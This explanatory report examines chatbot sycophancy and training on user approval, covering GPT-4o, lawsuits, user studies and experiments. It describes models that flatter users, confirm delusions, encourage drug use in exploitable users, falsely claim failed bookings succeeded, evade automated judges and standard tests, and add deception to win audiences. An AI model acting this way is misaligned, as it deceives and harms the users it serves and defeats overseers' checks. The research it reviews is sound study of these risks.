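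In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. That October, the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's condition, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The comparison tested how the models handle people in difficulty, and a model could improve at that while still overpraising business plans. According to the Journal article in To Vima, from early 2026, researchers still found some sycophancy in all AI chatbots.

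OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, and many users protested. Some felt that they had lost a friend. Others had practical objections. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay and found GPT-5 worse at both. Within days Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. Complaints had thus led OpenAI to bring back a flattering model four months after earlier complaints had pushed it away from one.

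### The return of growth targets

In the October 2025 message that linked to the goal of 5% more daily users, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to the Journal article that Low reposted, OpenAI had also declared a "code orange" that spring over the sycophancy crisis.

A company can attract people with faster or more accurate answers, so such a target alone is not evidence of distortion. It is worrying when combined with Turley's complaint that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, because that complaint would naturally lead staff to look at the model's tone. OpenAI continued its safety work in the same month, and said that changes to GPT-5 had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65%. Around the same time, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the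 serious mental health issues and could relax some restrictions, and customers gained a choice of personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 asked staff to make "better use of user signals" and gave as an example that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. Signals of this kind had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Fortune reported that OpenAI needed the growth because it was counting on raising another $100 billion and increasing its subscription revenue to satisfy investors.

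Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The known passages of the memo don't go that far. The Journal reported that Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT becomes warmer without becoming overly agreeable. This is possible in principle, since a moderate weight on approval did much less damage than a large one in Meta's experiment with hearts. Whether OpenAI succeeds depends on whether its tests for sycophancy are good enough and whether it would hold back a popular model that failed them.

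### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his life and that OpenAI put profits ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues he broke its terms of use and had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act.

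Many other families also sued. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to the local outlet Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida became the first state to sue in June 2026, and eight states filed parallel suits in October over safeguards for children, the elderly and other vulnerable users, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*.

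Reports up to the start of December 2026 mention no trial date and no ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. In April, a federal judge ruled against OpenAI on a procedural question in a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one in state court on behalf of his mother's estate, but the judge found them different enough for both to continue (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

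The April update can explain very little of the alleged harm, because OpenAI withdrew it in less than a week. Adam Raine had already begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The lawsuits are mostly about GPT-4o over the whole time it was available, including versions that caused no public outcry.

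Several of the complaints allege a commercial motive. The one filed for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, describes ChatGPT as a platform designed to maximise engagement, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Other complaints claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week in May 2024 to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's next announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. If that is true, competition may have weakened the model's safeguards without anyone aiming to make it more flattering.

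The plaintiffs have to prove the last two links of the chain, a change in the user and the resulting harm. They can use chat logs to show what the model wrote, which in some cases was alarming, but it is much harder to show that a person who was already ill or in distress would otherwise have lived. The suits may still produce better evidence about the first two links, incentive and measure, if OpenAI's internal messages and test results are made public in court.

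### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, while the Journal thought it could be hundreds of thousands. According to the Journal's sources, another reason was that OpenAI was finding it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models, as officials had said in internal meetings.

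More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, said that her AI persona had made her more confident, and that losing the model could lead some users to suicide. These accounts have the same weakness as the plaintiffs' cases, because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. Some users tried to build their own versions using the API, which still gave software developers access to GPT-4o.

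A company interested only in engagement would probably have kept a model that some subscribers loved. But OpenAI gave up little engagement by retiring it, since nearly everyone had already moved to newer models. OpenAI also tried to keep part of GPT-4o's appeal. It said that feedback from the model's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds.

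These controls make it harder to say when a warm chatbot is acting against its user's interest. HH flattered people who hadn't asked for flattery. But many of the petitioners knew that critics considered GPT-4o sycophantic and wanted it anyway, and some compared the criticism to the old panic about violent video games.

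## Flattering advice and what users come to believe

Unlike the petitioners who defended GPT-4o, someone who asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to miss a friend's wedding may not suspect flattery and may take a sympathetic answer for an impartial one. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied this ordinary kind of flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026.

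### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers gave 11 leading models three sets of texts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had ruled that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or meant to do. On the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. They sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

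The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because it is roughly the average of the three results, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side, so only 885 of the median model's replies to the 3,027 requests for advice were counted.

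Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got flattering replies and people who got critical ones.

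| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which comes closest to normal use. They also appeared in what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, not just in their ratings. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. One likely reason is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

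The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and criticism may account for much of them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their 1,099 participants each discussed a conflict once, and those who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results can be right. Together, they suggest that a chatbot that merely stopped agreeing would achieve less than one that pointed out the user's mistakes.

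### Whether flattery pays

Participants in the *Science* experiments rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They often described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest".

These preferences could keep flattery in a product by influencing both the reward signal and the choice of which version to release. A company that removed the flattery would probably see its ratings and return visits fall. It would not be measuring the friendships that its users failed to repair, so the change would look like a mistake in its own data. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

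However, a stated intention to return doesn't necessarily lead to revenue. The 13% is a rise in an average rating, not in visits, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone came back. People who come back bring in money only if they subscribe or see advertisements. Testers did return most to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, but it differed from the other versions in more than its flattery.

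Other experiments suggest that the demand for flattery levels off. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how useful and enjoyable a chatbot had been and whether they wanted to use it again, and gave them a real incentive to answer the last question truthfully. A version instructed to be more sycophantic scored lower than the ordinary one on usefulness and enjoyment, and probably on willingness to use it again, although that difference was only weakly significant. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

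*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy first, and two with different degrees of flattery. Users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either flattering version above the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a standard test.

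Ibrahim and colleagues found a clearer preference for flattery when people asked for personal advice. After short chats with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% of 500 participants wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those participants were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Together, these experiments give companies a reason to keep roughly the amount of flattery their models already have, and to avoid models that noticeably push back. They give much less reason to expect companies to keep competing to make their models more flattering, except perhaps in products that people use mainly to feel understood.

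### Political opinions and factual beliefs

A chatbot that agrees with people about their quarrels could also harden their opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), using three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. But the researchers had made the sycophantic chatbots that way on purpose. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's review of the results.

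Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts and validation. The one-sided facts accounted for the change in people's attitudes, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. A chatbot could therefore harden opinions without complimenting the user. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference. Biased information strongly affected participants' opinions of ranked-choice voting, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect.

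One-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and wants to know the rule behind them. She guesses "even numbers that go up by two" ($H$), but the true rule is "any even numbers" ($T$). By Bayes' rule, each new example $d$ should change her odds as follows:

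$$\frac{p(H \mid d)}{p(T \mid d)} = \frac{p(d \mid H)}{p(d \mid T)} \times \frac{p(H)}{p(T)}$$

An impartial source picks its examples from the true rule and will soon produce one like 2-8-14, which rules out her guess. An agreeable chatbot picks examples that fit what she has just said, such as 8-10-12. That sequence is much more likely under her narrow rule than under the true, broader one, say ten times as likely. If she starts with even odds and believes the source is impartial, two such examples leave her 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. This can happen without any bias on her part, because she is mistaken about how the chatbot chose its examples.

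Batista and Griffiths gave this puzzle to 557 people, who worked with GPT-5.1 over three rounds. Of those who used the default version, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences of even numbers. The default version also raised confidence about as much as one with explicitly sycophantic instructions. When the model was instructed to praise participants' thinking, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did no visible harm beyond that of the default. The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had no evidence except the chatbot's examples, whereas someone with a question about vaccines can look elsewhere.

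Conlon and Schwardmann tested much more varied decisions, and their results are more reassuring. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, after saying which way they leaned. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than without a chat. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still didn't push people further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would polarise choices.

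This is probably because even a biased adviser mentions things the person hadn't thought of. On tasks with correct answers, the chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In the number puzzle, by contrast, an example that fitted the person's guess contained almost nothing that could correct it. How much sycophancy harms beliefs therefore seems to depend on whether people see any opposing information, and a chatbot that left out all of it could do more harm than an effusive one that included some.

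Chatbots can also change people's minds for the better. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises research in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot than from a person, because they thought the chatbot was less biased and less intent on persuading them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against those beliefs, and a product trained on users' approval would learn to do nearly the opposite.

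### From one conversation to a lasting belief

Most of the experiments on sycophancy measured opinions within minutes, so they don't show whether the effect lasts through the following days, when friends may disagree and the user may forget. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot's influence can last, but they studied sustained argument with specific evidence, and the effect of flattery may wear off faster.

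Ibrahim and colleagues ran the closest test. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either held 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble than people with the neutral one, and their certainty didn't grow over time.

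Their attitudes to other people did change slightly. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, and became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as before. The measure of satisfaction was exploratory. The experiment also doesn't show whether these differences would grow or disappear over months. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so a commercial chatbot that remembers its users could have stronger effects.

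### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments assign people a chatbot and usually a topic, so they can't show how often serious distortion occurs in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The analysis used automated summaries to protect users' privacy.

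They were interested in what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A single transcript rarely reveals this, so they mainly measured its potential. For false beliefs, Claude Opus 4.5 sorted conversations into four levels:

- none, where the assistant gave accurate information and corrected misunderstandings
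- mild, where it was sycophantic or let a small factual error pass
- moderate, where it validated questionable beliefs or gave biased information
- severe, where it confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism at the moderate and severe levels, and outright fabrication was rare. In some severe cases, the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were persecuting the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for this validation and then built on it.

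The researchers also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The true rate may be higher, because people who act on a false belief may not return to tell the chatbot. Errors by the classifying model could also make the estimate too high or too low. Even a rare problem can affect many people, since a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Claude's rates may not apply to other chatbots, which use different models and attract different users.

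Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often with visible regret. A company can thus use ratings to detect harms that users notice, while also getting better ratings when users adopt beliefs they don't know are false. Each rating covers a whole conversation, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid one.

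### Delusions

The most alarming reports are of people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people.

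Neither number shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. Journalists find cases through court papers and people who come forward, so their count is a poor measure of how common such crises are, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI's figure covers users who may be unwell, whether or not using the product made them so. In any group of 800 million people, some will have symptoms of psychosis or mania in any given week, and people in a manic state may write to a chatbot more than usual. The figures don't rule out harm either, since a chatbot could make many of these people worse without having started their illness.

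Chat logs give a better view of what happens during such a crisis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, provided by users or relatives who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

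Without similar logs from people who stayed well, though, we cannot tell whether 80% is unusual. Conversations also tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship, but it is unclear why. Such messages might keep a vulnerable person talking, or they might be more common among people who were already deeply involved. The same paper mentions a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but that evidence has the same limits.

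There is a plausible mechanism by which flattery could lead users to false beliefs. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT, in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into delusion by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Like the number puzzle, the model shows that this can happen, but not how often. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots using the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of those spirals.

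Companies could produce much stronger evidence than outsiders can. If an A/B test found a higher rate of apparent psychosis among users of the more flattering version, that would be good evidence that the flattery contributed. The test would need many users and careful privacy protection, and a few days would be too short for most people.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Some of the easiest remedies don't seem to work. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering content influenced people just as much in a neutral, machine-like tone as in a warm one. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it swayed their judgement about as much. Offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI does, also seems a weak safeguard, because most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the flattering one.

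Instructions to the model have a larger effect on what it writes. Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first and to change its answer only for a good reason. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, it stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. In live discussions of policy, people who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions, but no more likely to change them. In a separate writing task, the accuracy-first version did not lead to better emails. With about 50 people per version, each study could easily have missed small benefits. The drop in users' approval was large enough to detect, and such a drop is a problem for a company that judges its models by approval.

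A company could instead change how it scores replies in training. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into taking over the user's judgement. They then used a preference model, a type of reward model, to pick the best reply to each prompt. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The replies it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked at random, and sometimes it did not pick a better reply that was available. The researchers did not go on to train a model with a score that reliably favoured the better replies.

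## Experiments that train models on approval, sales, votes and clicks

Sharma and colleagues used scores only to choose among finished replies, which leaves the model unchanged. Other researchers have trained models on approval, sales or votes and looked at what the models learned. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. It appeared about five months before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that was partly trained on thumbs-up ratings.

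### Learning whom to manipulate

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the Llama model on both groups.

Some of the simulated users wanted a therapist's view of a habit such as gambling or drinking. Others wanted to book a flight or a table, were wondering whether to try something risky, or asked about politics. At first every user in a given setting rewarded bad behaviour, and harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The therapist began encouraging addictions. The booking assistant's tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and gave low ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant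 learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. One comparison used a model trained with 10% such users. A man three days clean of methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would get him through the working week. The model told him to take the dose when his notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but urged him not to when they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

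The notes described the exploitable users as gullible, which may have made them too easy for the model to identify. The researchers therefore replaced this description with a favourite colour, so that users who liked red rewarded encouragement and users who liked blue did not. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical and the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users, but also in 20% of conversations with the others. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were exploitable, so the tests don't show that the model could use such weak clues to find exploitable users if they made up only 2% of the total.

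The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues say that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They wanted to show that this behaviour can emerge, and did not estimate how often it does. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for harming them. The result suggests that even a small share could be enough for the behaviour to emerge if the model can recognise those users. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has a lot of information it could use to do so.

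The experiment provides little evidence for or against Russell's worry that a system trained over long periods would change its users to make them easier to please. The researchers tried rewarding the model over as many as ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than rewarding it over one or two turns.

### Why average scores hide the harm

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 2% of users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 4. Everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets an average rating of

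$$0.98 \times 8 + 0.02 \times 4 = 7.92$$

A chatbot that encourages everyone gets only 2.14. But one that encourages the 2% and is honest with the rest gets

$$0.98 \times 8 + 0.02 \times 9 = 8.02$$

Training on ratings therefore favours the chatbot that treats the two groups differently. The company's average rating rises by a tenth of a point, which looks like a small improvement. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations should expect to find about two harmful ones, even though the chatbot is now harming every exploitable user.

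A standard test could miss even those two, because its questions may not contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested their models with published measures of sycophancy and toxicity. Models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original Llama, and the therapist model trained with 2% exploitable users had scores indistinguishable from the original's.

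Tests built from the product's own conversations would work better, and so would breaking down the results by type of user. Outsiders can't easily do either. Even with the conversations, they may not know which users to look at separately, because the relevant trait could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

### Adding safety data and automated judges

A company that trains on user feedback would normally take precautions, so the researchers tried two. In one, they mixed examples of safe and unsafe replies into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on them would have believed the precaution had worked.

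The other precaution was having GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The team tried several versions, including one with a list of written principles and one with harmful replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every task. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

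In the therapy setting, the filter removed the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful advice from borderline ones that the judge had let through.

A company might also check the reasoning a model writes before each answer for bad intentions. Williams and colleagues found that this reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. In the methamphetamine case, the justification was that the man needed the drug to keep his job. Some of the reasoning mentioned keeping users dependent, but a reader looking for open malice would usually have found concern for the user. The researchers used an unusually insistent prompt to make the model explain its motives, and such explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer.

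The harmful behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models as well as in Llama. The Gemma-2 models have up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes), which is still small compared with commercial chatbots. A more capable judge than GPT-4o-mini might catch more of the behaviour, though a stronger chatbot might evade it in subtler ways.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

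In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write messages that beat competing ones. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. In the prompt for each task, El and Zou told the model to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article it was given.

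GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one message. The characters saw only the messages, so they couldn't check claims against a product description. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers could draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller for making things up.

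The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the message that most of the audience preferred and trains the model to write more like it. If $a$ is the source text, $m_y$ is the winning message together with the reasoning that preceded it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a text, then training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

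This quantity is small when the model considers winning messages likely. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the thoughts $t_i$ that each of the 20 characters had about the two messages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\right]$$

El and Zou set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. The idea is that a model learns more from customers' reasons for liking a pitch than from their approval alone. Neither formula has a term for accuracy, so training penalizes an invented detail only if the audience dislikes it.

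After training, each model competed against its original version on 1,024 products, candidates or articles it had not seen. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for figures that did not appear in the source in the other two. The table shows each trained model's win rate and the share of its messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Task | Model | Training method | Win rate against original | Flagged before | Flagged after |
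|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.41% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.04% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
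| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.16% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 54.87% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.44% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.51% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.82% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.43% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

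### How much deception the gains involved

The paper's abstract makes the result look more dramatic than these rows do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from Llama trained with two different methods. With rejection fine-tuning, sales rose 6.3% and misrepresentation rose 5.7%, while with text feedback, sales rose 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose 14.0%.

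The abstract combines election figures from two different models. Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points, and its messages contained 26.2% more unsupported figures (disinformation) and 8.5% more populist language. The abstract pairs that gain with increases of 22.3% and 12.5%, which belong to Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, a version that gained only 2.4 points. It therefore understates the increase in disinformation that accompanied the 4.9-point gain and overstates the increase in populist language. The abstract's social media figures all come from one model, Qwen with text feedback.

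The "6.3% increase in sales" is also a win rate 6.3 percentage points above the 50% that two equally good pitches would each get. A company whose pitches improved this much might take some customers from a rival, but its total sales wouldn't necessarily rise by 6.3%.

The percentage increases in harm are large partly because the starting rates were low. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% or 40%, depending on the training method, but this was a rise from 9 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 13 to 15, which could easily be due to chance. The paper reports how much the results varied when GPT-4o checked the messages three times. That measures the checker's inconsistency, but not how much the results would vary with another training run or set of products. By a rough calculation, Qwen's rise in unsupported figures on social media, from about 17 posts to 41 or 49, is the only increase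 in the table that is clearly too large to be due to chance when considered alone.

The checks are fairly crude too. A message counts as disinformation only if it contains a number that the source lacks. This catches real errors, as when Qwen or Llama (the paper doesn't say which) turned "at least 78" deaths in a bombing into 80, but it misses false claims without numbers and would flag a true statistic that the model remembered. People checked 20 examples for each kind of problem and, for most kinds, agreed with GPT-4o on 18. Twenty examples are too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches, which would match Qwen's original rate of misrepresentation.

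Detected deception can explain at most part of the models' gains. With text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales rose by about 6 percentage points, while the share of pitches flagged as misleading rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, this would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Most of it must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. By the same calculation, unsupported figures could explain up to two-fifths of Qwen's gain in social media. Llama won more likes there while adding fewer unsupported figures than before.

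These results fit the claim that competition gives models no reason to avoid deception. They fit less well with the paper's stronger claim that models succeeded by becoming less aligned. Qwen's sales pitches are the oddest case, because misrepresentation appeared to increase even though the model barely improved at selling.

El and Zou also checked for populist language and for posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. Both increased in all four trained models. Populist language was already common, and the share of Qwen's campaign statements containing it rose from 26.7% to about 30%. El and Zou looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which human speechwriters also use because voters respond to them. They accept that populism can express genuine public feeling, but count it as misalignment when a model adopts it only because it wins approval.

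### Testing the results on other audiences

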